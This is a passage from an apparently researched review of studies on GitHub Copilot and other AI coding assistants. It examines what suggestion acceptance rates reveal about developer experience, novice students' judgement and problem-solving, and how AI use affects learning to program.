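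Public accounts of the trial have often been more confident. In a February 2025 draft, Cui and colleagues wrote that Copilot significantly raised task completion for recent hires and junior developers but not for longer-serving and senior ones. The June version omits that sentence. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ, because the second estimate may be less precise. MIT Sloan quotes Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, as saying that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect." That fairly describes a 7% or 13% estimate with a wide margin of error, but it doesn't mean there is no effect.

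The contrast is sharper when the researchers compare everyone offered Copilot with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The offer raised pull requests by 15% among recent hires and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving developers, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. This comparison might matter to an employer deciding who should get a licence. But Cui and colleagues caution that it combines how many people took up the tool with how much it helped those who did. Some of the difference must arise because recent hires were more willing to try Copilot.

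Time at Microsoft is also a debatable measure of experience. The median is between two and four years, so a programmer who joined last year after two decades elsewhere counts as a recent hire. Copilot may help such a programmer because they don't yet know the company's code, even though they are experienced at programming.

Earlier output is the measure closest to the one in *Sea Change in Software Development*, which also counted recorded activity. Both studies find a clear difference on these measures, but it is much smaller at Microsoft, at 1.7 points, partly because Cui and colleagues compared halves, while Dohmke and colleagues compared the top and bottom fifths. Across both studies, the evidence that less active developers accept more suggestions is stronger than the evidence that developers with fewer years of experience do.

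### Why group averages do not settle the individual case

In the table, the Microsoft groups that differed most in acceptance differed least in what they gained, the opposite of what we would expect if acceptance were driving the gains. Developers grouped by job level differed by only half a point in acceptance but by 33 points in gains, while those grouped by earlier output differed by 1.7 points in acceptance and 9 points in gains. Three noisy comparisons among the same developers can't disprove a link, but a half-point difference in acceptance is very unlikely to have caused a 33-point difference in output. Junior developers may gain more because they have more to look up, or because coding takes up more of their week.

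Even if groups with higher average acceptance rates always gained more, that would not show that individuals who accept more suggestions gain more. Suppose Copilot raises the output of every recent hire by 39% and of every longer-serving developer by 13%, whatever their own acceptance rate. If recent hires accept 25.4% of suggestions on average and the others 24.3%, the group averages match those at Microsoft exactly. Yet within each group, someone who accepts 15% gains as much as someone who accepts 50%, so a manager could not use recent hires' acceptance rates to work out which of them Copilot was helping more.

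Acceptance rates also vary far more between individuals than between these groups. Among the 21 programmers Mozannar and colleagues studied, rates varied by more than 40 percentage points, so groups whose averages differ by one or two points probably overlap almost completely.

### The same rate from worse judgement or easier work

The two explanations for the higher acceptance of less experienced developers can produce identical numbers. Suppose each suggestion is either good or bad. Let g be the share of good suggestions, a the share of good ones that a developer accepts, and b the share of bad ones that the developer accepts. Then

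acceptance rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b

The invented figures in the table reproduce the gap in acceptance rates from *Sea Change in Software Development* in two ways. In the first, both developers see equally good suggestions, but the less experienced one accepts more of the bad ones. In the second, both judge suggestions equally well, but the less experienced one does more routine work, for which Copilot makes better suggestions.

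| Explanation | Developer | Good suggestions (g) | Good ones accepted (a) | Bad ones accepted (b) | Acceptance rate | Bad share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse judgement | Less experienced | 40% | 60% | 13% | 31.8% | 25% |
| Worse judgement | More experienced | 40% | 60% | 4% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Easier work | Less experienced | 51% | 60% | 3% | 32.1% | 5% |
| Easier work | More experienced | 41% | 60% | 3% | 26.4% | 7% |

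The two cases have nearly the same acceptance rates but need different responses. If the less experienced developer has worse judgement, a quarter of the suggestions they accept are bad, so the developer needs closer review or more training. If they have easier work, only 5% are bad, a lower share than the experienced developer's, and extra review would waste time.

The gap could also arise because experienced developers reject more good suggestions. If 40% of the suggestions each developer sees are good, and both accept 4% of the bad ones, but the less experienced developer accepts 74% of the good ones and the experienced developer accepts 60%, their acceptance rates are 32.0% and 26.4%. An expert may turn down correct code because they already know what they want to type or prefer a different style. In this case, the less experienced developer gets more use out of Copilot without being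 any more careless.

The logs do not record whether a suggestion was good, so no adjustment to them can separate these cases. A researcher could estimate g, a and b directly by asking experts to grade a sample of all the suggestions each group saw, including ignored ones, or could show both groups the same suggestions on the same task. The second approach would hold g constant, so only judgement and preference could explain a difference in acceptance rates.

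### What evidence there is for each explanation

The HTTP server experiment, described earlier, gave every participant the same task, so easier assignments cannot explain the differences between them. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* reports that people with fewer years of professional programming saved more time with Copilot, though the evidence falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Developers who coded for more hours a day also benefited more, as did those aged 25 to 44 compared with younger ones. It is a little odd that both older and less experienced people gained more, and with 95 participants these comparisons are fragile. Still, participants had to pass a fixed set of tests, so they did not save time by handing in code that failed them. This supports the view that less experienced developers benefit, at least on a task that suits the tool, but it doesn't show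 how many bad suggestions they accepted along the way.

The Microsoft trial gives weak evidence against the idea that less experienced developers accept more suggestions because their judgement is worse. If recent hires were accepting a lot of broken code, their builds should have failed more often once they had Copilot. Cui and colleagues estimate no change in the build success rate for recent hires and a 3% fall for longer-serving developers, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Comparisons by job level and earlier output give similar results. However, a successful build shows only that the computer could process the code, so a program that calculates the wrong tax can still build successfully.

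At Accenture, Copilot users ran 92% more builds, but their build success rate fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been working by trial and error, accepting a suggestion and then building the program to see if it worked. This could be a sensible way to use a fast tool, and it resembles the deferred checking that Mozannar and colleagues observed. O'Brien and colleagues also note that frequent accepters may be consciously choosing to verify later. If so, a high acceptance rate would reflect when developers check their code rather than how well they check it.

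After developers adopted Copilot, the share of pull requests that Microsoft's reviewers approved rose by about 10%, which suggests that quality did not suffer overall. The number of review comments also seemed to rise, but the estimate is far too imprecise to interpret. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers had no access to the code, so they could not check whether the extra pull requests were as good as the old ones.

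Poor judgement may also create work for other developers. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, note that if quality declines as the volume of code grows, experienced developers must review and repair more code from less experienced contributors. The junior developer would have a higher acceptance rate and more pull requests, while a senior colleague would lose time to the repairs. Cui and colleagues measured the output of the person using Copilot, so their estimates by experience would miss most of that lost time.

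Some evidence suggests that experienced developers want different things from AI. Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk analysed survey answers from 3,380 developers and found that coding experience did not predict whether people used AI tools, whereas time at the company did in the Microsoft trial. However, experienced developers were more likely to see AI as a junior colleague or a content generator, or to give it no role at all. People who think of Copilot as a junior colleague may well inspect its suggestions more strictly, though the survey did not record acceptance.

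Frustration could also affect acceptance rates. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025), a plan for an experiment with at least 32 developers, proposes that irrelevant suggestions frustrate experts and slow them down, while suggestions help novices who are stuck. The experiment would switch automatic suggestions on and off and record both groups' screens. If the theory is right, experienced developers would have lower acceptance rates partly because Copilot interrupts them when they don't need help. The gap would then partly reflect when suggestions appear, which would make it a poor guide to skill.

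Less experienced developers probably gain more from Copilot on average, and the clearest evidence is their output rather than their acceptance rate. It is still unclear whether they also accept more bad code. Both could easily be true, since someone can save a lot of time on routine code and still miss more of the errors in the rest.

### Would the pattern hold for coding agents?

The comparisons by experience above all concern inline suggestions, which appear whether or not the programmer asks for them. A coding agent works from an instruction, and the programmer then accepts or rejects a whole set of changes. The quality of those changes therefore depends more on how well the programmer describes the task, and experienced developers may be better at that.

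Better instructions would raise g in the formula. Suppose an experienced developer gets good changes from an agent 60% of the time and a less experienced one 45% of the time, and both accept 60% of the good changes and 3% of the bad. Their acceptance rates would be 37% and 29%, reversing the order GitHub found for inline suggestions, even though neither developer's judgment of code had changed. The experienced developer might equally reject more changes, because they notice problems that a less experienced colleague would miss.

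METR's 2025 trial included only experienced developers. Cui and colleagues studied Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it offered completions at the cursor. So neither study can show how acceptance of agents' work varies with experience.

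## What does acceptance rate show about students solving a programming problem?

A student's acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well they are coping with a problem. In the most detailed study so far, beginners who finished in minutes had nearly the same rate as beginners who were lost, and some who relied heavily on AI had low rates. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in which researchers watched students work and could see things that a log of accepted suggestions doesn't record.

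### Slow accepts, shepherding and drifting

*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how students in an introductory course use Copilot. In April 2022, 19 students at a private American university each had 30 minutes to write part of the game Minesweeper in C++. The program had to read a grid of mines and empty squares, then replace each empty square with the number of mines next to it. None had used Copilot before. The students took part one at a time, thinking aloud while a researcher sat in the room and took notes.

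Some students made slow accepts, typing out a visible suggestion instead of pressing Tab. Participant 4 typed out a suggested loop character by character, pressed Tab to accept the code Copilot offered to put inside it, and later typed out another suggested loop. A log that counts Tab presses would show one acceptance, although the student had used three suggestions. The researchers suspect that novices feel unsure about inserting large amounts of someone else's code into their files. They also point out that typing out examples is practice that can help beginners learn.

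Other habits raise the acceptance count. Thirteen of the 19 students at least once accepted a suggestion and then deleted it unchanged, which the researchers call backtracking. Many students also spent most of the session adapting Copilot's code and wrote very little from scratch.

The researchers group slow accepts, backtracking and adapting as shepherding, which means spending most of one's time trying to get Copilot to produce the right code. Participant 9, for example, repeatedly accepted, rejected and adapted suggestions, then typed one out near the end. Shepherding can lead to a high or low acceptance rate. A student who accepts rough blocks and edits them will have a high rate, while one who keeps rewording a comment until Copilot offers something suitable will have a low one.

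Drifting means moving from one suggestion to the next without a plan, often accepting code, adjusting it, deleting it and starting again. Participant 13 accepted many suggestions, including some that could not have helped, and never adapted any of them. Near the end, the student said Copilot seemed to be "generating what I'm thinking". Drifting tends to raise the acceptance rate because each cycle adds an acceptance. Suppose a drifting student sees ten suggestions, accepts six with Tab and deletes all six, while a classmate types out six of ten suggestions by hand and keeps the code. Ordinary telemetry would record an acceptance rate of 60% for the first student and zero for the second.

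The researchers' notes record 93 acceptances and 64 rejections, an acceptance rate of 59%. This isn't comparable to the 27% in GitHub's telemetry, because the software counts every suggestion that appears, while an observer presumably records a rejection only when the student visibly considers the suggestion.

The students were also using Copilot for the first time. Participant 10 accepted several suggestions while apparently believing that Copilot would check the program for correctness, as the course's automated marking system did. Students with more practice would probably not make that mistake.

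### Twenty-one students and one problem

Several of the same researchers then studied students who already knew the tools. *The Widening Gap* repeats an experiment from before AI assistants existed, in which 31 students had 35 minutes to write a short C++ program. The program reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more were positive or negative. In the new version, 21 of the 27 students in an introductory course took part and could use both Copilot and ChatGPT. They had started learning about loops two weeks earlier. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen, and answered questions afterwards.

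These students had received more guidance than most. Their professor, who was one of the researchers, had programmed with Copilot in front of the class since the first day and often discussed its mistakes.

The researchers looked for metacognitive difficulties, in which students fail to notice where they stand in solving a problem. The earlier experiment had identified five. A student may have the wrong idea of how to solve the problem, solve the wrong problem, or be unable to let go of such a mistake. A student may also skip the planning and get lost in the code, or refuse to abandon a wrong program because it looks nearly finished. The researchers found all five again and added three that using AI caused or helped to hide. Constant suggestions broke some students' concentration, wrong suggestions misled some, and some had fallen behind in the course without realising it.

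Ten of the 21 students had at least one of these difficulties, yet 20 of the 21 finished the program, including nine of the ten who struggled. A teacher who saw only the finished programs would have missed those nine. The researchers doubt that the nine would have finished without AI, and they judged that most of the students who struggled thought they understood more than they did. In the earlier experiment, without AI, 11 of the 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 knew that they had failed. The two groups came from different years, so the comparison can't prove that AI made the difference.

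Acceptance rate records something about how a student arrived at a program, but a novice's acceptances can include wrong code, as the researchers objected and the sessions show. Student 21, who accepted 46% of suggestions, began by accepting a line that created five variables for storing numbers. The student deleted one because the example in the instructions had four inputs, then built a program that read exactly four numbers, with Copilot filling in the repeated conditions. The program passed 1 of 25 tests. Student 11, who accepted 37%, took a line that added each number to a running total, although the task was to count the numbers.

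In both cases the suggestion was reasonable C++ and would have raised the acceptance rate like any other, but it did harm by giving the student a wrong idea of the problem. The researchers remark that student 21 could not easily reason a way out of the mistake because Copilot had done the reasoning that led to it.

### Did the struggling students accept more?

*The Widening Gap* reports that students with metacognitive difficulties accepted 34.1% of suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the other students. The researchers take this as a sign that less prepared students have more trouble telling which suggestions are worth accepting.

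These averages don't match the paper's table of individual results. The published averages and standard deviations can be reproduced only by counting student 1, who had five difficulties, among the students who had none. Moving student 1 to the right group gives averages of 32.5% for the ten students who struggled and 25.1% for the eleven who did not, which narrows the gap from 9.6 percentage points to 7.4. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +18 points, so chance could explain the whole difference.

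The gap also depends on students 11, 13, 14 and 21, who all struggled and accepted between 37% and 53% of suggestions, more than anyone else. The other six who struggled accepted 23% on average, slightly less than the students who had no difficulties. The medians of the two groups, which are less sensitive to extreme values, are 31% and 28%.

Suppose a teacher used these rates to decide whom to help and picked the ten students with the highest rates. Six of them would be struggling and four would be doing fine. Ten students picked at random would include about five who were struggling.

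The four very high rates may still be a sign of one kind of trouble. Three of these students had started with a wrong idea of how to solve the problem, and two of them were the only students the researchers recorded as misled by a suggestion. That link is partly a matter of definition, since students are unlikely to count as misled by a suggestion they didn't accept. The paper's table records a different problem for the six struggling students with lower rates. All six had rushed past the early stages of problem solving and lost track of where they were, and several then turned to ChatGPT for code. Looking only for very high rates could therefore miss this second kind of trouble. But the pattern comes from looking through ten students' results after the fact, so it needs testing on new students.

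Acceptance rate was no better as a guide to speed. The paper doesn't report the correlation between acceptance rate and completion time, but the data in its table give r = 0.00. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.43, which rules out a strong relationship in either direction but not a moderate one. The rank correlation is also close to zero. By contrast, the number of difficulties a student had (r = 0.69) and the student's course grade (r = −0.73) both correlated strongly with time. The students therefore differed in ways that mattered for the task, but acceptance rate did not reflect those differences.

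The study covered one problem in one course at one university, with tools from around 2023. The researchers had to judge from recordings which difficulties each student was experiencing. Two of them labelled the first sessions separately and discussed their disagreements until they reached good agreement, but another team might have labelled some difficulties differently. Two of the labels also seem to be swapped between the paper's table and its descriptions of individual students, though this doesn't change who counts as struggling.

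### Similar rates, different sessions

Individual sessions show why the average rates are hard to interpret. The table sets out six of them.

| Student | Suggestions accepted | Minutes taken | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 33% | 5 | Read and accepted a loop and the output code |
| 17 | 31% | 29 | Failed to combine ChatGPT's code with their own, then pasted in its whole program |
| 3 | 31% | 13 | Typed out a few one-line suggestions |
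| 1 | 18% | 35, unfinished | Rewrote a wrong solution several times |
| 7 | 17% | 28 | Copied programs from ChatGPT |
| 2 | 10% | 7 | Ignored nearly every suggestion |

Students 19 and 17 accepted almost the same share of suggestions, but one took nearly six times as long as the other. Student 19 began by naming three variables "num", "pos" and "neg", and Copilot used these names to suggest exactly the loop the student wanted. The student read it carefully, compared it with the instructions and accepted it, then did much the same with the code that prints the answer. Student 17 stalled after writing a few lines and turned to ChatGPT. The eye tracker showed the student looking back and forth between ChatGPT's program and their own, and copying pieces into the wrong places. The student eventually deleted everything and pasted in ChatGPT's version. Student 17 later said Copilot "makes solving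 stuff quicker".

Low rates were just as ambiguous. Student 2 had a clear plan and accepted only 2 of 20 suggestions, many of which were misleading or wrong. With so few suggestions, one more acceptance would have raised the rate from 10% to 15%. Student 1 also turned down most suggestions, but mainly because they distracted from the solution the student was pursuing, which could not work. "No, go away," the student told Copilot. After the student learned from ChatGPT that the program needed two counters, Copilot's suggestions became very useful and the student began accepting them, but too late to finish.

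The quality of the suggestions thus depended partly on the student. Copilot continues whatever is already on the screen, so it tends to extend a student's mistakes as well as their good work. Student 4 misread the task and began testing whether numbers were odd or even. Copilot then suggested a nearly complete program for counting odd and even numbers, and the student accepted it. The suggestions fitted the code on the screen but were useless for the assignment. Copilot kept suggesting odd-and-even code even after the student noticed the error.

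It is hard to infer a student's judgement from their acceptance rate, even when the whole class has the same problem, because a better plan can raise the rate by getting better suggestions from Copilot. Easier work can have the same effect for working developers. Student 19 may have accepted three times as large a share of suggestions as student 2 because Copilot offered student 19 more code worth accepting.

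A student's acceptance rate depends on whether slow accepts are counted. The researchers describe all of Student 3's acceptances as slow accepts, so a log of Tab presses would have shown a rate of zero instead of 31%. One of Student 2's two acceptances was also slow, so the same log would have halved that student's rate to 5%. Student 3 later said of Copilot, "I didn't use it, I try not to." The student may have felt they were going to write the same code anyway, or may not have noticed Copilot's influence. The researchers warn that students' own reports of how much they use AI may be unreliable.

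### Code that never enters the rate

The acceptance rate doesn't count code that a student copies from ChatGPT. Student 7 accepted 17% of Copilot's suggestions, one of the lowest rates in the class, but depended on AI more than most students. Copilot's first long suggestion seemed overwhelming, so the student opened ChatGPT and asked for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave the instructions and a full program. The student read the first instruction, then scrolled down to the program and copied it. It used a kind of loop the student didn't recognise, and the student had to ask the researcher how a loop stops. After two more rounds of copying and correcting, the program passed every test.

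Student 15 also accepted 17% of suggestions, but finished in 12 minutes without difficulty. A teacher who saw only the Copilot log could not tell these two students apart.

The same gap in the record appears among more advanced students. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025) studied ten third- and fourth-year students at Oregon State University. All had earned an A or A− in a web development course, and almost none had used Copilot. They extended an existing web application of 3,818 lines, which is closer to most professional work than writing a short program from scratch. Each student spent up to 30 minutes adding one feature without Copilot, then up to 30 minutes adding a similar feature with it. The features were a box for entering a distance in miles or kilometres and a way to choose a profile picture.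 Most students could not finish a feature in that time, so the researchers compared times on the first of its three parts, which everyone completed.

With Copilot, the students finished this part in 14 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes without it, a reduction of 34.9% (p = 0.04). They also passed an average of 6.3 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2 (p = 0.01). However, every student used Copilot second, after spending up to half an hour in the same application, so practice could account for some of the improvement. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) used the same tasks in the same order with 15 graduate students and found gains at least as large, though it mainly examined whether the students understood the code.

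Shihab and colleagues also coded recordings of the sessions second by second, which shows how students with Copilot actually put code into their files.

| Activity | Share of code-writing time with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Typing or editing by hand | 52.5% |
| Pasting code from Copilot's chat window | 21.3% |
| Inserting code through Copilot's inline chat | 9.3% |
| Accepting inline suggestions | 6.6% |
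| Changing or deleting suggestions just accepted | 3.7% |

The students spent more than three times as long pasting from chat as accepting inline suggestions. These times don't show how much code came from each source, since pressing Tab takes a moment and may add several lines. But pasting is quick too, so chat was probably an important source of these students' code, and the acceptance rate would not count code pasted from chat.

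Shihab and colleagues then compared the four students who passed the most tests with the other six. The weaker group spent a significantly larger share of its writing time pasting from chat. The stronger group tended to spend more time accepting inline suggestions, but the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of what *The Widening Gap* found, where struggling students accepted more on average. Short inline suggestions may suit people who already know roughly what they want to write, while chat can produce a whole feature for someone who doesn't.

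Ten students are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers ranked them by tests passed both with and without Copilot, so the stronger group may have been better programmers already, and their skill may have shaped how they used the tool. The study also measured the time students spent accepting suggestions, not the share they accepted.

### Knowing which suggestions to ignore

*The Widening Gap* suggests that the faster students had begun to develop "negative expertise", here meaning the ability to recognise bad suggestions and ignore them. The term comes from the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued in *Negative Expertise* (1994) that an expert knows what to avoid as well as what to do, and saves time by never considering many bad ideas. Such knowledge is hard to study because, he wrote, it "never appears in behavior".

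Student 20 glanced at Copilot's suggestions, kept to a plan and dismissed one suggestion with "No I don't want that." Copilot's log would record this only as a rejection. An eye tracker can show whether a student looked at a suggestion, but only what the student says or does next can show why they ignored it.

Negative expertise doesn't always lead to success, either. Student 8 read a suggested loop that would have added up the numbers, correctly decided it was wrong and ignored it. But the student didn't know what to write instead, got stuck, and eventually rebuilt the program to match ChatGPT's. Student 8 accepted only 20% of suggestions. On its own, that rate would look like careful judgement, but it wouldn't show that the student lacked a plan.

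Teachers have started to train this skill directly. *Fostering Responsible AI Use Through Negative Expertise*, by MacNeil, Prather and colleagues, presents a quiz that looks like autocompletion and mixes correct code with distractors. *Scaffolding Autocomplete* (2026) uses a similar exercise to compare showing students one suggestion with showing them several. Both are based on the idea that working out why code is wrong is part of learning the concept.

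### Suggestions that are wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure students' judgement more directly by showing them suggestions known to be bad. Hutchison and colleagues did this with 55 Java students in the second course of an introductory sequence. The students had up to an hour to solve the rainfall problem, a standard exercise, using Clover, which suggested one line at a time. Clover mixed its ordinary suggestions with "attention checks", lines that did not fit what the student was trying to do. For example, a student building a counter might see a line that subtracted one instead of adding one. The researchers did not warn the students about these lines. A student failed a check by accepting the line and leaving it unchanged, at least at first.

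Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with Tab also failed a larger share of the checks, and the correlation was strong (ρ = 0.73). Some of this is arithmetic, since a student who accepted 80% of suggestions without reading them would fail about 80% of the checks. If all students accepted suggestions this way, the correlation would be almost perfect. But if everyone could spot the bad lines, nearly all students would pass nearly all the checks, however many good suggestions they accepted, and the correlation would be weak. The strong correlation therefore suggests that frequent accepters were taking bad lines along with good ones.

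This is the best evidence that a high acceptance rate can reflect students' poor attention. But acceptance was barely related to whether they solved the problem. Tab acceptance had a correlation of −0.10 with tests passed, and with 55 students the confidence interval is about −0.36 to 0.17. Failing the attention checks was only slightly more strongly correlated with tests passed (ρ = −0.17).

The test scores were coarse, which may hide a real relationship between acceptance rate and success. Twenty-two students passed all 26 tests, and the class average of 10.4 implies that the other 33 passed none. A student one small error away from a working program therefore got the same score as one who had written almost nothing. Students could also accept a bad line and repair it later. Those who ran their code more often tended to pass more tests (ρ = 0.26) and to spend less time looking at each suggestion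 before acting. Hutchison and colleagues think some students may have accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to check the logic.

Slow accepts were the only behaviour associated with failing fewer checks, perhaps because typing out a line gives a student time to notice what is wrong with it. Even so, students immediately modified 53 of the 71 slow accepts that Clover recorded.

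Novices may do better when they expect mistakes. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland in 2025. The students described a program in ordinary language, and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, the platform normally replaced it with a version containing a small, realistic bug, so students could rarely finish by prompting alone. If the code failed because of a poor prompt, the platform left it unchanged. The instructions warned students that the assistant was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. After each failed run, students could see a test their program had failed.

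Over 2,636 sessions, students responded differently to bugs the platform had planted and faults caused by their own prompts, though they weren't told which was which. When the bug was planted, they were more likely to edit the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When their prompt was at fault, they more often rewrote it, for instance by adding a missing condition. Many beginners could evidently find and repair a small fault once they knew from a failed test that there was one. Clover's students had no such warning, and the bad lines appeared while they were writing. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a precise comparison, but how often students keep bad code probably depends on the setting as well as on their skill.

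Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs because current models often solve introductory exercises correctly, which leaves students little reason to inspect the code. Newer models will therefore change what acceptance rate can show about a beginner. In the earlier studies, many suggestions were wrong, so accepting nearly everything could lead a student badly astray. When nearly all suggestions are right, a student who accepts everything will usually finish quickly with a correct program, as will a student who reads each line and accepts it for good reasons.

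## Does accepting code go with understanding it?

Students who finish with the same correct program may differ greatly in how well they can later explain it, repair it or write a similar one without help, and that later performance matters most for someone learning to program.

The editor logs an acceptance when the student presses Tab, whether or not the student later works out what the code does. Finishing the task is also weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be. Qiao and colleagues point out that teachers have often treated a working program as a sign of understanding, because students generally had to work out how code behaved before they could extend or debug it. An assistant that supplies the code lets students skip that step. To find out what they have learned, a teacher or researcher has to test them without the assistant.

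### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a test with 52 programmers, who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. None had used Trio before, but they were not novice programmers. All of them used Python at least weekly, and only four had been coding for three years or less.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

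Everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The group with AI took roughly 23 minutes on average, against 25 for the other group, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.39). The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz (p = 0.01), so judging the groups by finished tasks would have given the wrong idea of which had learned more. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without in its summary, *AI assistance coding skills*.

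Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The median participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio itself, for example by never waiting for an operation to finish. The gap in quiz scores was also widest on the debugging questions. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers broke the quiz down by question type only after the fact and did not deliberately vary how many errors people encountered.

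The trial covered about an hour of learning and measured it immediately after the tasks. Participants had been told to work fast and had little reason to remember Trio. The trial also used chat instead of inline suggestions. Shen and Tamkin expect autocomplete to harm learning more, because a programmer doesn't have to think of a question, but they did not test this. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

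### Same code, different scores

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
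| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The two people in the highest-scoring group and the four who had the assistant write everything all took their code from the AI. Their sessions looked much alike until the two began asking follow-up questions. The two averaged 86% on the quiz and the four averaged 39%, but a log of accepted code would not distinguish them. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who worked without AI.

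These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. A programmer who is more curious, or who already knows something about this kind of programming, may both ask more questions and score higher. So the table can't show that asking for explanations would have raised the scores of the people who delegated everything.

In the recordings, nine participants pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it. Those who pasted finished sooner, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ noticeably. In the study by Hutchison and colleagues, slow accepts were associated with fewer failed attention checks. Both findings could be true if retyping a line helps people notice that it is wrong but doesn't help them understand why a correct line works.

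### Beginners who learned as much with AI

An earlier experiment with real beginners found no such loss. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. Over three weeks, the learners worked through up to 45 short programming tasks at their own pace. Of these learners, 33 could describe what they wanted in ordinary language and have a code generator insert the code. The generator was based on Codex, Copilot's early model. The other 36 had no AI. The researchers paired learners by their scores on a test about Scratch, a visual programming language for children, and randomly assigned one of each pair to each group.

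After writing each program, learners had to modify it without AI. All the later tests were also without AI.

| Test | Codex group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code during training (Codex available) | 80% | 44% |
| Modifying code during training | 66% | 58% |
| Writing code the day after training | 61% | 63% |
| Modifying code the day after training | 60% | 59% |
| Writing code a week later | 59% | 50% |
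| Modifying code a week later | 48% | 35% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The Codex group's 36-point lead in writing code disappeared when they had to work without AI, so their scores with it greatly overstated what they could do alone. But they did no worse alone than the others, even though they had submitted Codex's code unchanged in about half of the tasks where they used it.

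The groups were so small that finding "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a real one. For writing code the day after training, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 17 points worse for the Codex group to 13 points better. That range includes a loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment. A week later, the interval runs from about 7 points worse to 25 points better, which makes a large lasting loss unlikely.

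Learners who had some grasp of programming seemed to benefit most from Codex. Among those with higher Scratch scores, the Codex group averaged 86% on writing code a week later, and those without it averaged 63%. Among those with lower scores, the averages were 34% and 36%. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people and the researchers made many comparisons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Why the two experiments disagree

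The modification tasks are probably the most important difference. After each use of Codex, the younger learners had to change the program by hand, which is hard to do without working out how it runs, whereas Shen and Tamkin's participants could paste in an answer and move on. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that their learners may have picked up Python from these tasks. If so, their experiment shows that AI does little harm when a course also makes students practise without it.

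The groups without AI also differed widely in how well they could work alone. The experienced programmers mostly solved the Trio tasks on their own and learned from their errors. Beginners without Codex often got stuck, and only 9 of the 36 completed the final topic, compared with 23 of the 33 who had Codex. People learn much less from errors they can't fix. The younger learners also had three weeks instead of an hour, and instructors who returned wrong answers with personal feedback. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only guess how much each matters.

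In *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023) examined each task submitted by the same 33 Codex users. When learners got the whole program from a single prompt, it scored 96% on average, but they scored only 62% on the modification task that followed. When they wrote the program themselves, they scored lower on it (63%) but higher on modifying it (73%). When they mixed their own code with Codex's, they scored 77% and 73%.

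Task difficulty may explain some of this reversal. Learners used Codex on 48% of the basic tasks and 84% of those involving loops and arrays. Programs with loops are harder to modify, whether a learner or Codex wrote them. Learners who relied more on single prompts tended to do worse on the final tests, and those who mixed approaches tended to do better, but neither trend was statistically significant.

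Other experiments on AI and learning disagree in a similar way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. It also describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The same contrast recurs across these studies, but participants again chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not be what caused the difference.

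### University students who finish more and remember less

University students using current tools also seem to finish more without learning more. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants who had ChatGPT averaged 89% on a coding assessment, while 26 without AI averaged 69%. The group without AI scored higher on quizzes about the material, both immediately afterwards and later. Immediately after the session, 85% of the group without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. By the later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

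Recalling a line of code is different from understanding it, but code is hard to explain if you don't remember it. The ChatGPT users also spent less time with the material, averaging 5.9 minutes on one task, about half as long as the others. Their lower retention may partly come from less practice.

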